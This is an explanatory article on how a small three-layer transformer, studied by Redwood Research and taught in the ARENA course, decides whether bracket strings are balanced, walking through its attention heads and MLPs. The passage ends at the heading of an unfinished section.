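# How small transformers decide whether brackets are balanced

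## What is the task, and which network was taken apart?

A string of brackets is balanced when all its brackets form pairs, each an opening bracket with a closing bracket somewhere to its right, and the pairs sit side by side or one inside another. Programs that parse code or arithmetic routinely check this, and for a single kind of bracket the check takes only a few lines of code. Researchers have trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to make the same judgment from labelled examples. They then examined the weights and internal activations to work out what procedure the networks had learned. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability.

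The main case is a three-layer transformer that a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took apart and described in 2022. The task is useful for research because its rule is short and exactly known, so researchers can compare what they find inside the network with the correct calculation. Knowing the rule doesn't tell researchers how the network works, though. *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, a study guide from arena-in-12-weeks, points out that a network can match every target by a different internal method from the one people expected.

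### Two conditions for a balanced string

The formal definition is recursive. The empty string is balanced, and if A and B are balanced, then so is (A)B. No other string is balanced. Mathematicians call balanced strings Dyck words, after Walther von Dyck. This definition is awkward to apply to a long string, but an equivalent check requires only counting.

Read the string from right to left and keep a running number, the elevation, which starts at zero, goes up by one at each ) and down by one at each (. The elevation at a given position is therefore the number of ) minus the number of ( from that position to the right-hand end. The string is balanced exactly when it passes two tests:

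- The equal-count test: the elevation is back at zero once the scan has taken in the whole string, so there are as many ( as ).
- The horizon test: the elevation is never negative at any position along the way.

Four short strings cover every combination of passing and failing.

| String | Elevation after each bracket, from the right | Equal-count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | passes | passes |
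| `(()(` | −1, 0, −1, −2 | fails | fails |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | passes | fails |
| `()))` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | fails | passes |

Only the first is balanced. Counting totals is not enough to rule out the third, `())(()`, which has three brackets of each kind, but whose third bracket has no opening partner and whose fourth is never closed. The last string has two closing brackets without a partner, but the horizon test alone does not rule it out because its elevation stays above zero throughout.

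A balanced string passes both tests. Each ( has its partner further right, so any stretch that runs from some position to the right-hand end contains the partner of every ( in it. The stretch therefore has at least as many ) as (. Over the whole string the brackets come in pairs, so the totals match.

Conversely, any string that passes both tests is balanced. To show this, we can pair the brackets by scanning from the right and keeping a pile of unpaired closing brackets. Each ) goes on top of the pile, and each ( is paired with the top one, which is then removed. As long as every ( has a ) to pair with, the height of the pile is the elevation. If the elevation never drops below zero, the pile is never empty when we reach a (, and if the elevation finishes at zero, no ) is left over. Always pairing with the top bracket keeps the pairs from crossing.

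Counting works because the networks discussed here handle only one kind of bracket, ( and ). With two kinds, the string `([)]` has the right totals and never closes more brackets of either kind than it has opened, but its pairs cross. A program then has to keep track of which bracket was opened last, and two counters aren't enough for that.

### Why reading from the right is just as good

Most programmers would scan from the left, adding one for ( and subtracting one for ), and reject the string if the running balance ever went negative or failed to end at zero. The two scans always reach the same verdict. Write b(k) for the left-hand balance after the first k brackets, e(i) for the elevation at position i, and n for the length of the string. Splitting the string just before position i gives

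b(n) = b(i − 1) − e(i).

If the totals are equal, b(n) is zero and e(i) = b(i − 1). The two scans then give the same values, shifted by one position, so one goes below zero if and only if the other does. In `())(()`, the left-hand balance is −1 after the third bracket, and the elevation is −1 at the fourth. If the totals are unequal, the two scans can give different results, but the string has already failed the equal-count test and is unbalanced regardless of the horizon test.

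That last case matters for labeling mistakes. Read from the left, `(()(` never goes negative (its balances are 1, 2, 1, 2), but read from the right, it drops below zero at the first step. The arena-in-12-weeks guide has a similar example, `(()(()`. A string with too many opening brackets has a negative elevation at position 1, so it always fails both tests when read from the right. A string that fails only the equal-count test must therefore have too many closing brackets.

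The right-to-left convention comes from the network. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the 2022 write-up, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the network as scanning from the right. They suggest this is probably because the verdict comes out at the left-hand end of the sequence. They also call the two-test procedure a natural algorithm, and note that Codex and GPT-3, two OpenAI models of the time, generated something similar when prompted to balance brackets.

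### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. This network's vocabulary has five tokens: the two brackets, a start marker written [BEGIN], an end marker, and a padding marker that fills the space after short strings. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each later component computes a result from the stream and adds it back in, so the stream is always the starting value plus every result added so far.

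Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position q, a head computes a score against every position k it may look at, and turns the scores into weights a(q, k), which are positive and sum to one. It also applies a fixed linear map to the vector at each k, giving v(k). Its output at q is the weighted average

a(q, 1) · v(1) + a(q, 2) · v(2) + …

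and so on over all the available positions. The scores depend on the input, so a head can spread its weight differently for different strings, but the map that produces v(k) is the same every time. It's worth keeping in mind that the result is an average and never a total. If a head spreads its weight evenly over ten identical vectors, its output is the same as for two of them.

The other component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce the vector that it adds to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. In the copy of the network that students work with, the nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron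 outputs zero until its input crosses some level, and a few together can turn a smoothly varying quantity into something close to a yes or a no. Attention can't do much of that by itself, at least not with a single average.

Layer norm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. In this network, every attention layer and every MLP reads a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself stays unnormalised, an arrangement called pre-layernorm. The stream therefore remains a plain sum, and we can measure how much each head or MLP added to it. However, a final layer norm just before the output divides by a quantity that depends on the whole sum, so the contributions of separate parts to the output are not exactly additive.

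A final linear map turns one vector into two numbers called logits, one for "balanced" and one for "unbalanced". The probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the logits. If they are equal, each answer has a probability of 50%, and if one is larger by eight, its answer has a probability of about 99.97%.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single string is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives each label a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. The loss is close to 0 for a confident right answer but large for a confident wrong one, reaching 4.6 if the correct label got a probability of 1%. This asymmetry makes the loss much more sensitive than accuracy, and it explains some odd-looking numbers in the tests that Redwood later ran on its explanation.

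### The network and the people who studied it

Redwood Research took the bracket network apart in internal work that was still unpublished when the 2022 write-up came out. The write-up summarises the conclusions of that work and tests them by swapping activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should not hurt the network's performance. It is one of four posts in Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* series, which is named after the test. The others are the main post, its appendices, and a post on a small language model. The draft lists eight names, Lawrence Chan's first, and credits the work to Redwood's interpretability team.

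Chan and colleagues say they chose such an easy problem so that they could concentrate on finding a clear and complete explanation and checking it carefully. Because the task has a simple algorithm, it was also easier to reason about what the network might be doing. They did not claim that large language models would be as easy to explain. Redwood Research later named the bracket study as one of those on which it modelled REMIX, a month-long interpretability programme that it first ran in the winter of 2022–23. In describing the programme, Redwood said that almost no interesting behaviour of any machine-learning model had yet been explained, even in tiny ones.

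Many people now meet the network through teaching material. Callum McDougall created ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a course in AI safety engineering. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists the "Balanced Bracket Classifier" as exercise set 1.5.1 in the course's chapter on interpreting transformers. O'Rourke and McDougall, reporting on the second round of the course, say that they based the curriculum partly on Redwood's own machine-learning bootcamp. The exercises are free online, and ARENA scheduled its ninth in-person round for October and November 2026.

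The network has three layers, each with two attention heads and an MLP. Researchers name each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the last layer. The copy that ARENA supplies to students has a residual stream 56 numbers wide and 56 neurons in each MLP, according to arena-in-12-weeks. Its 168 neurons are few enough for a person to look at every one.

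An input always has 42 positions. Position 0 holds [BEGIN], followed by up to 40 brackets, an end marker, and padding in any remaining positions. The network has no causal mask, so each position can attend to any other, before or after it, except padding. An ordinary chatbot does have a causal mask, which limits each position to itself and earlier positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, treat this left-to-right processing as the usual setting for language models.

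The network could not work with a causal mask, because the final linear map computes the verdict from the vector at position 0 alone. The token there is [BEGIN] for every string, so that vector starts with no information about the brackets. With a causal mask it would never receive any, since all the brackets lie to its right. Without the mask, attention heads can bring the information to position 0. They are the only route, because the MLPs don't move information between positions. Much of the later analysis is about which heads write to position 0 and what they write there.

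### What the network learned from

The training set had 100,000 labeled strings. About 92% were random strings of even length. Balanced strings are rare among random ones, so the team raised their share to about 26%. The rest of the training set consisted of the empty string, strings of odd length, and strings that other models had misclassified.

If every string of 40 brackets were equally likely, about one in eight would have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and only one in 21 of those would be balanced, which is roughly 0.6% of all strings. Without the adjustment, a network could have scored over 99% at that length by always answering "unbalanced".

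The write-up's appendix calls the training set "class-balanced", which would ordinarily mean that half the strings are balanced, but a few lines later it gives the share as 26%. The lower figure looks right, because the special cases and tricky strings are too few to bring the share up to half even if all of them were balanced. A shuffling test also supports it. When Chan and colleagues shuffled the labels of the random strings, the network's answers still agreed with the labels 61% of the time. A nearly perfect network would agree about 61% of the time if 26% of the strings were balanced, and only 50% of the time if half were.

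On the random strings, the network's loss is 0.0003 and its accuracy is 99.99%, or about one mistake in ten thousand. To be this accurate, it probably has to use the order of the brackets in some way. If it only compared the number of opening and closing brackets, it would accept every unbalanced string in which the two are equal. If Redwood's generator was anything like a series of fair coin flips, such strings make up about 12% of the unbalanced strings of length 40 and a larger share of the shorter ones, so the network's accuracy would be far below 99.99%.

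The network performs poorly on the tricky strings, so Chan and colleagues set out to explain only how it achieves its low loss on the random ones. They write that if they were starting over, they would train it on random strings alone.

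## How does the first layer compute the proportion of open brackets?

To use the order of the brackets, the network needs something like the elevation at each position. Head 0.0, the first of the two heads in the first layer, provides a close substitute. At each position i, it adds a vector to the residual stream that depends on the open proportion p_i. This is the fraction of brackets from position i to the end of the string that are open. In a string of n brackets, p_1 covers the whole string and p_n covers only the last bracket.

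A head's output is a weighted average, so explaining it requires knowing both the weights a(q, k) that the head gives to each position and the vector v(k) that it takes from each. As arena-in-12-weeks points out, attention weights show where a head reads from but not what it writes. Chan and colleagues examined both the weights and the vectors.

### Where the head looks

The position that collects information is called the query, and the positions it collects from are the keys. Since head 0.0 reads the starting vectors, each of its scores depends only on the tokens at the query and the key and on their positions. With two brackets and 40 positions, there are 6,400 combinations, few enough to tabulate in full. Heads in later layers are harder to study this way because the vectors they read also contain information from elsewhere in the string.

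Chan and colleagues noticed that when the query is a (, the score is almost the same whether the key is a ( or a ), for every pair of positions. The head turns scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total (the softmax function), so the weights at a ( depend almost entirely on its position and the string's length. Length matters because the head cannot attend to padding, so a shorter string has fewer positions to share the weight.

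If the scores depended on the key's bracket, the head would compute the wrong proportion. Suppose an opening bracket scored 0.69 higher than a closing bracket in the same place. Since e^0.69 is about 2, each opening bracket would get twice the weight of each closing bracket. In a string with three of each, opening brackets would then get two-thirds of the weight instead of half.

For strings of 40 brackets, Chan and colleagues plotted the attention weights as a grid, with a row for each query and a column for each key. Most of the weight lies on and above the diagonal, a pattern they call roughly upper triangular. Each ( spreads most of its attention more or less evenly over itself and everything to its right. Positions to its left get a smaller, mostly even share, which I will leave out of the calculation until after the main result.

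Without a causal mask, the head can only tell left from right by using the position vectors. In the student copy these are sinusoidal, meaning that they consist of sines and cosines of the position at various frequencies. A score is a sum of products, each with one factor from the query and one from the key, and sinusoidal vectors allow it to include terms such as

sin(ω(k − q)) = sin(ωk)·cos(ωq) − cos(ωk)·sin(ωq).

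If the frequency ω is low enough, this term is positive when the key is to the right of the query and negative when it is to the left. A sum of several such terms at different frequencies can approximate a step, with high scores on one side of the query and low scores on the other.

The regularity in the scores applies only to queries that hold a (, but the network doesn't need the open proportion at other positions. Scanning from the right, the elevation starts at zero and falls only at a (, so only a ( can take it from 0 to −1. Any string that fails the horizon test therefore has a ( at which p_i is above 0.5. The equal-count test also uses position 1, but a string that starts with a ) is unbalanced whatever the totals are.

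### What the head writes

To get v(k), the head multiplies the normalised vector at position k by two learned matrices, V and O, which together form the head's OV map. Chan and colleagues calculated the result for each kind of bracket at each position and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

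The vectors for each type of bracket point in nearly the same direction at every position. Those for ( have a cosine similarity of at least 0.994 with their mean, v_open, and those for ) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with their mean, v_close. The two means have a cosine similarity of −0.995, so they are within about six degrees of pointing in opposite directions. Two random directions in a 56-dimensional space would nearly always have a cosine similarity between −0.4 and 0.4.

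So a bracket's position determines how much weight it gets, and its type determines which of two vectors that weight multiplies. Suppose, for now, that the head at position i gives equal weight to every bracket from i onward and none to the rest. A fraction p_i of the weight falls on opening brackets and the remaining 1 − p_i on closing ones, so the output is

p_i·v_open + (1 − p_i)·v_close.

This leaves out the attention to [BEGIN] and the end marker, which Chan and colleagues say makes no noticeable difference to the output.

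Because the two vectors are nearly opposite, the output varies along just one direction. Let m be their midpoint, (v_open + v_close)/2, and d half their difference, (v_open − v_close)/2. Then v_open is m + d and v_close is m − d, and the output becomes

m + (2p_i − 1)·d.

The vector m is the same for every string, so it carries no information about the brackets. It is also short: if v_open and v_close are equally long, a cosine similarity of −0.995 makes m only about 5% as long as either. Chan and colleagues drop it and use the approximation

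φ(p_i) = (2p_i − 1)·d.

If all the brackets from position i onward are open, this is d. If they are all closed, it is −d, and if exactly half are open, it is zero.

The vector the head writes for a ( must also have the same length wherever the ( appears, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. If the vector were longer for a ( near the start of the string than for one near the end, the early one would count for more. Chan and colleagues say that the vectors don't depend on position, but the figures they give are only for direction.

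### A ratio instead of a count

Write e_i for the elevation at position i, and L_i for the number of brackets from there to the end, which is n − i + 1. Of these brackets, p_i·L_i are open and (1 − p_i)·L_i are closed. Subtracting the first number from the second gives the elevation:

e_i = (1 − 2p_i)·L_i, which gives p_i = ½(1 − e_i/L_i).

The factor 2p_i − 1 in the head's output is therefore −e_i/L_i, the elevation divided by the number of brackets, with its sign reversed. Since L_i is always positive, dividing by it cannot change the answer to either test. The elevation is zero exactly when p_i is 0.5, and negative exactly when p_i is above 0.5. (The 2022 write-up says at one point that a proportion below 0.5 fails the horizon test. This is a slip, and contradicts the definition given just before it.)

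Here are the values for two strings from the earlier table, the balanced `(())()` and the wrongly nested `())(()`.

| Position i | L_i | Bracket in `(())()` | e_i | p_i | Bracket in `())(()` | e_i | p_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | `(` | 0 | 1/2 | `(` | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5 | `(` | 1 | 2/5 | `)` | 1 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 4 | `)` | 2 | 1/4 | `)` | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3 | `)` | 1 | 1/3 | `(` | −1 | 2/3 |
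| 5 | 2 | `(` | 0 | 1/2 | `(` | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1 | `)` | 1 | 0 | `)` | 1 | 0 |

At position 1 the two strings have the same open proportion, so the network cannot distinguish them by that number alone. Position 4 shows that the second string is unbalanced, because two of the three remaining brackets are open. The bracket at that position is a (, as it must be under the argument about elevation.

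Head 0.0 computes its output for all positions at once, directly from the input vectors, so it can only average them. It can't keep a running count that changes by one at each bracket, as a program would. If we count each ( as +1 and each ) as −1, their average is the number of ( minus the number of ), divided by the total number of brackets, which equals −e_i/L_i.

Both tests depend only on whether the count is positive, negative or zero. Because the layer computes a ratio, the same surplus produces a weaker signal in a longer string. With four brackets, three open and one closed, p_1 is 0.75. With 40 brackets, 21 open and 19 closed, the surplus is again two, but p_1 is only 0.525. Nesting errors can produce an even weaker signal. If a string of 40 brackets has equal totals and begins with `())`, the elevation at position 4 is −1 over 37 brackets, and p_4 is 19/37, or about 0.514, which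 the later layers have to distinguish from 0.5.

### The same ratio in earlier transformers

Two years before the Redwood write-up, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, found this kind of ratio in other small transformers. They began with a theoretical construction that has a causal mask and equal attention scores, so position i gives each of the first i symbols a weight of 1/i. An opening bracket has the value +1 and a closing bracket −1, so the attention output at position i is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets, divided by i. This is the nesting depth divided by the length read so far, or 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of brackets read so far that are open. Head 0.0 computes the same quantity, apart from the direction of reading.

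Bhattamishra and colleagues then looked for this construction in trained networks. The network they examined most closely had learned Shuffle-2, a language with two kinds of brackets. Each kind must balance on its own, but pairs of different kinds may cross, so `([)]` is valid. They found that individual numbers in the attention output correlated with the depth-to-length ratio for each kind of bracket, at about 0.99. The attention weights were uniform, and the value vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes, as in the construction. In a network trained on Boolean expressions, where the amount to count depends on how many arguments an operator takes, the sizes of the value vectors varied with that number.

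Unlike Redwood's, these networks saw only valid strings and had to predict, after each symbol, which symbols could legally come next. The evidence is also correlational, since a close match between an activation and a ratio doesn't by itself show that the network's answers depend on that activation. Still, two groups of transformers with different training tasks and opposite reading directions ended up with a very similar calculation. I take that as decent evidence that averaging opposite values is an easy solution for attention to learn, rather than an oddity of one training run.

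The depth-to-length ratio does not determine the depth. In a string of only opening brackets, the ratio is 1 at every position, whether the depth is one or fifty. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues used this example to show that a transformer whose only positional information comes from a causal mask cannot recognise balanced strings with a depth cap of two or more, because it cannot detect when the string has reached the cap. Redwood's task has no such cap, so this limitation doesn't apply.

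The mask also helped these networks by removing everything to the right of the query, so uniform attention over the remaining symbols is enough to produce a different ratio at each position. The networks did well without position vectors, and on long strings they did better without them. After training on Shuffle-2 strings of up to 50 symbols, a network with only the mask was right on 93.0% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols, compared with 63.3% for one with absolute position vectors. Redwood's network has no mask. If its head 0.0 attended uniformly to all positions, it would compute the same average at each one and lose all information about order. The head therefore has to learn to ignore the brackets to the left of the query, which it does only partly.

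### Attention to earlier brackets

Softmax gives every available position a weight above zero, so lower scores for the brackets left of the query can shrink their weights but cannot remove them. Their share of the attention also depends on how many brackets are on each side. Suppose, for illustration, that each bracket before the query gets a twentieth of the weight of each bracket from the query onward. In a string of 40 brackets, a query at position 21 has 20 brackets before it and 20 from itself onward, so the earlier ones get less than 5% of its attention. A query at position 40 has 39 brackets before it and none after it, so the earlier ones get 39/20 = 1.95 units of weight against 1 for the query's own bracket, or about 66% of the total.

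Chan and colleagues therefore replaced the open proportion with an adjusted version. Take a query at position q in a string of length n. The prefix is everything before q, and the suffix is everything from q onward. Let b be the total attention that the head pays to the prefix (this b is unrelated to the left-hand balance from the previous section). They estimated a value of b for each q and n from the attention pattern, and assumed that the weight is even within the prefix and even within the suffix. The adjusted open proportion is

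p_adj = b·p_prefix + (1 − b)·p_suffix,

where p_suffix is the old p_q and p_prefix is the fraction of the earlier brackets that are open.

At position 1 there is no prefix, so b is zero and p_adj equals p_1, which leaves the equal-count test unaffected. At every later position, Chan and colleagues found that b is less than (q − 1)/n, the prefix's share of the string's length. If the head attended evenly to all the brackets, b would equal that share. The head therefore gives each bracket in the suffix more weight than each bracket in the prefix.

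We can test whether p_adj, instead of p_i, is at most 0.5 at every position and still classify every string correctly, as long as we combine the result with the equal-count test. The equal-count test rejects all strings with unequal totals, whatever the result of the other test. For strings with equal totals, the following proof slightly rearranges the one by Chan and colleagues.

Write w for (q − 1)/n. The proportion for the whole string is an average of the two parts, weighted by their lengths, and with equal totals it must be one half:

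w·p_prefix + (1 − w)·p_suffix = 0.5.

Subtracting both sides from p_suffix gives

p_suffix − 0.5 = w·(p_suffix − p_prefix).

The definition of p_adj can also be written as p_suffix − b·(p_suffix − p_prefix). Subtracting 0.5 and using the previous line to replace the difference between the two parts, we get

p_adj − 0.5 = (1 − b/w)·(p_suffix − 0.5).

Since b is less than w, the factor 1 − b/w is positive. So p_adj is above 0.5 exactly when p_suffix is, and the adjusted test fails at the same positions as the original.

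The formula also shows that when the totals are equal, the stray attention pulls the proportion toward 0.5, but not past it as long as b is less than w. In `())(()` at position 4, p_prefix is 1/3, p_suffix is 2/3 and w is 1/2. If b were 0.2, p_adj would be 0.6 instead of 0.67, which is still a failure but a less obvious one. If b equaled w, the factor would be zero and p_adj would be 0.5 at every position. If b were larger than w, p_adj would fall on the wrong side of 0.5 and the test would give the wrong answer.

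When the totals are unequal, the two proportions can be on opposite sides of 0.5. In `))))(`, the suffix at the last position is a single opening bracket, so p_5 is 1. Based on the plain proportion, head 0.0 should write its strongest "too many open" signal there. But the four brackets before it are all closed, so p_adj is 1 − b. If more than half of the attention goes to those four brackets, p_adj is below 0.5 and the head writes in the "closed" direction instead. The unbalanced string then passes the adjusted horizon test at every position, but it fails the equal-count test because p_1 is 0.2.

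Chan and colleagues found this problem when they compared the largest p_i in each string with the output of head 2.1, the last-layer head whose output indicates the result of the horizon test. Many strings that ended in a ( had a largest p_i of 1, yet the output of head 2.1 didn't clearly mark them as unbalanced. These strings often had far more closing than opening brackets, like `))))(`. The relationship was much clearer when they used the largest p_adj instead.

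The opposite disagreement occurs in strings with too many opening brackets. In `(((()`, the suffix at position 4 is `()`, so p_4 is 0.5 and the position passes the original test. The three brackets before it are all open, so any attention to them lifts p_adj above 0.5, and the position fails the adjusted test. This never causes the adjusted test to reject a string that the original would accept, because a string like this already fails both tests at position 1. But positions that pass the original test can still carry evidence that the string is unbalanced. This is the main reason p_adj improved the explanation's score when Chan and colleagues tested it by swapping activations.

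The adjusted proportion is still a simplification, because the real weights are not perfectly even on either side of the query. Chan and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause some of the network's mistakes.

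## How do the later layers turn proportions into a verdict?

Head 0.0 produces a proportion p_i between 0 and 1 at each position i, but the verdict depends on two yes-or-no questions: whether p_1 is exactly 0.5, and whether any p_i is above 0.5. According to Chan and colleagues, the MLPs of layers 0 and 1 turn the proportions into something close to a yes or a no at each position. Attention heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 then bring the results to position 0, where the final linear map computes the verdict.

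### From a proportion to a yes or a no

The network needs the MLPs to compare each open proportion with 0.5 before it pools the results at position 0, because an unbalanced string can have a lower average proportion than a balanced one. In the balanced string `()()()`, the six open proportions average 0.37, while in the unbalanced string `)((())` they average 0.32. The second string has a nesting error at position 2, where p_2 is 3/5, but the low proportions near its right-hand end bring the average down.

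Each MLP neuron starts from a weighted sum of the 56 numbers at one position, plus a constant. Head 0.0's contribution to those numbers is roughly (2p_i − 1)·d, where d is a fixed vector. Write x for 2p_i − 1, which is zero when p_i is 0.5 and positive when p_i is higher. If a neuron's weights line up with d, its input rises with x, and if they point the opposite way, its input falls. (This ignores the layer norm in front of the MLP, which rescales the vector.)

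One such ReLU neuron cannot pick out x = 0. As x increases, the neuron's output either never falls or never rises, whereas a detector for "exactly half" has to go up and come down again. Three neurons are enough, as an example with made-up weights shows. Give them the inputs x + 0.05, x and x − 0.05, and let the MLP's second matrix multiply their outputs by 20, −40 and 20. For strings of 40 brackets, position 1 gives these results:

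| Opening brackets | p_1 | x | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.475 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |

The sum is 1 when the totals of opening and closing brackets are equal and 0 otherwise. It rises and falls in a narrow peak between 19 and 21 opening brackets, but no string of 40 brackets has an x strictly between 0 and 0.05, so the slopes of the peak don't affect the result. The same three neurons work for shorter strings of even length, because the possible values of x are further apart.

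The horizon test needs a step instead of a peak, because any proportion up to and including 0.5 is acceptable. Two neurons with inputs x and x − 1/39 and output weights 39 and −39 can produce this step. Their weighted sum is 0 whenever p_i is at most 0.5, and 1 once x reaches 1/39, the smallest positive value x can take in a string of 20 opening and 20 closing brackets. This value occurs at position 2, when 20 of the remaining 39 brackets are opening brackets and p_2 is 0.513.

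So the step has to be steep. Every balanced string has a proportion of exactly 0.5 at position 1, and many also have it at later positions where one balanced piece follows another. The network would flag errors in balanced strings if the step began slightly below 0.5, and would miss errors near the start of a long string if it began much above 0.5.

Two successive MLPs can also test for equality. In the first, one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x). Their sum is |x|, the absolute value of x. A single neuron in the second MLP can then compute ReLU(1 − 20|x|), which gives the same peak as the three neurons in the table. One neuron is enough here because its inputs have already been through a nonlinear step.

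The real neurons behave less tidily, and their role is less well established. The arena-in-12-weeks guide describes a threshold-like distinction between zero and nonzero elevation in the MLP neurons at position 1. The course notebook's plots of neuron activity against elevation support this, but the guide notes that they don't show that the network needs those neurons. A neuron could follow elevation closely and still have little effect on the verdict, for example if the later heads ignore the direction it writes in. Chan and colleagues also did not test which individual neurons carry out either test.

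The arrangement in which attention averages and an MLP then applies a threshold also appears outside bracket networks. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes something similar in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Small. Certain heads in the first layer approximately build linear summaries of the surrounding text, and later MLP layers use these summaries to detect properties of the text as a whole. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The summaries are much harder to define exactly than an open proportion, so the resemblance is only in how the parts are arranged.

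### Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result from position 1

After the MLPs act at position 1, the vector there contains the result of the equal-count test. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy this result to position 0.

Copying is straightforward for an attention head. If position 0 gives nearly all its attention to position 1, the weighted average is nearly v(1), the vector the head takes from position 1. The head's fixed linear map can turn the direction that encodes "unequal totals" into one that the final linear map converts into evidence for "unbalanced". The head can use the same position for every string because the first bracket is always at position 1 and the position vector there is always the same.

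Within each layer, attention runs before the MLP, so head 1.0 reads position 1 after only the layer 0 MLP has acted on it, while head 2.0 reads it after the MLPs of layers 0 and 1. Any sharpening by the layer 1 MLP can therefore affect the verdict through head 2.0 but not through head 1.0.

Chan and colleagues found that both heads also carry information about whether the first bracket is open. They call the combination the start-open-and-equal-count test, or count( for short. A string passes only if its totals are equal and it begins with a (. Position 1 holds everything the test needs. Its vector contains the first bracket's token vector from the start, so attention in the first layer doesn't have to supply that information.

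In logic, the check on the first bracket adds nothing. Suppose a string begins with a ). The elevation at position 1 is then one higher than at position 2:

e_1 = e_2 + 1.

If a string that begins with a ) passes the horizon test, e_2 is at least zero, so e_1 is at least one and the string fails the equal-count test. A program that correctly runs both tests would therefore reject every such string without checking the first bracket separately.

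The network also checks whether a string begins with a (. Chan and colleagues estimated how strongly head 2.0's output moved the verdict on each string, and coloured the points by whether the string had equal totals of ( and ). Head 2.0 still pushed many strings with equal totals toward "unbalanced", and these strings began with a ). The two groups separated more cleanly when they coloured the points by whether the string both began with a ( and had equal totals. The results for head 1.0 were similar. The arena-in-12-weeks guide has a comparable plot for the student copy, but it leaves out strings that begin with a ), so it cannot show this check.

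There are good reasons for training to produce a redundant check like this. Among strings of 40 brackets that have equal totals but wrong nesting, 21 out of every 40 begin with a ), so checking the first bracket is enough to reject just over half of them. The horizon test can reject them too, but the margin may be very small. If the first bracket is a ) and the other 39 bring the totals level, p_2 is 20/39, only slightly above 0.5. By contrast, the difference between the token vectors for ( and ) doesn't shrink as the string gets longer.

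Head 0.0 may provide another reason for the check on the first bracket. The regularity in its attention scores was found for queries that hold a (, so p_1, the open proportion at position 1, may be less accurate in strings that begin with a ). In those strings, the check makes the accuracy of p_1 unimportant. This is an inference from how the head works, and nobody has shown that it is why the check developed.

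### Head 2.1 searches for a nesting error

The equal-count result is always in the same place, but a nesting error can occur anywhere. Head 2.1 therefore has to pool horizon-test results from up to 40 positions so that one failure is enough to reject the string. Averaging can dilute a single failure. In a string of 40 brackets, position 0 can attend to 42 positions, including itself and the end marker. If head 2.1 spread its attention evenly, one failure would supply only 1/42 of the output, or about 2%.

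Chan and colleagues found that the head's attention concentrates on the failing positions instead. Suppose, for illustration, that each failing position gets a score 6 higher than every other position. Since e^6 is about 403, a single failing position has 403 times the weight of each of the other 41, so it gets 403/444 of the attention, or 91%. Three failing positions together get 97%. The head's output is therefore almost the same for one failure as for several, but very different when there are none.

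If no position fails, all the scores in this example are equal, and the head averages the vectors from 42 positions that passed. As long as those vectors are alike, the length of the string doesn't affect the average.

The signal that the MLPs write at a failing position raises that position's attention score, so position 0 reads from there. It also determines the vector that the head takes from that position, which pushes the output toward "unbalanced". Both effects are necessary, because the other positions would outweigh the failing one if its score were no higher than theirs, and attending to the right position would pass on nothing about the error without a distinctive vector there.

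The open proportion at a ) may be unreliable, but every string that fails the horizon test also fails it at a (, so head 2.1 doesn't have to detect the failure at every position where it occurs. The head can also use the vector at the end marker, which Chan and colleagues found carries some information about the last bracket. This is useful because a string that ends in a ( cannot be balanced.

The evidence for this route is weaker than for the copying from position 1. The arena-in-12-weeks guide says this about the student copy, and Chan and colleagues call their own explanation of what head 2.1 reads especially vague. They describe well which positions the head picks out, but not how the neurons at each position compute the signal.

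### Adding the pieces together

A balanced string has to pass both tests, so the network must compute the equivalent of a logical AND. Chan and colleagues describe no separate component for this. Heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 all add their outputs to the vector at position 0, and the final linear map converts the sum into the two logits.

Addition can work as AND if any one failure outweighs everything in the string's favour. Suppose the "balanced" logit is 8 higher than the "unbalanced" one when all three heads detect no failure. Suppose also that failing the start-open-and-equal-count test lowers this difference by 16, through heads 1.0 and 2.0 together, and that failing the horizon test lowers it by another 16, through head 2.1. A string that fails one test then ends at −8 and one that fails both ends at −24, so the network rejects either string with great confidence.

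The amount each failure subtracts determines which logical rule the network applies. If each failure subtracted only 6, a string with one failure would end at +2, and the network would give it an 88% probability of being balanced. Only strings that failed both tests would end below zero, at −4. The same components would then compute a logical OR, accepting any string that passed at least one test.

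In the real network, the final layer norm keeps two failures from counting for exactly twice as much as one. The heads' roles also overlap, and head 2.0 sometimes pushes toward "unbalanced" when the only fault is in the nesting.

### Five strings through the circuit

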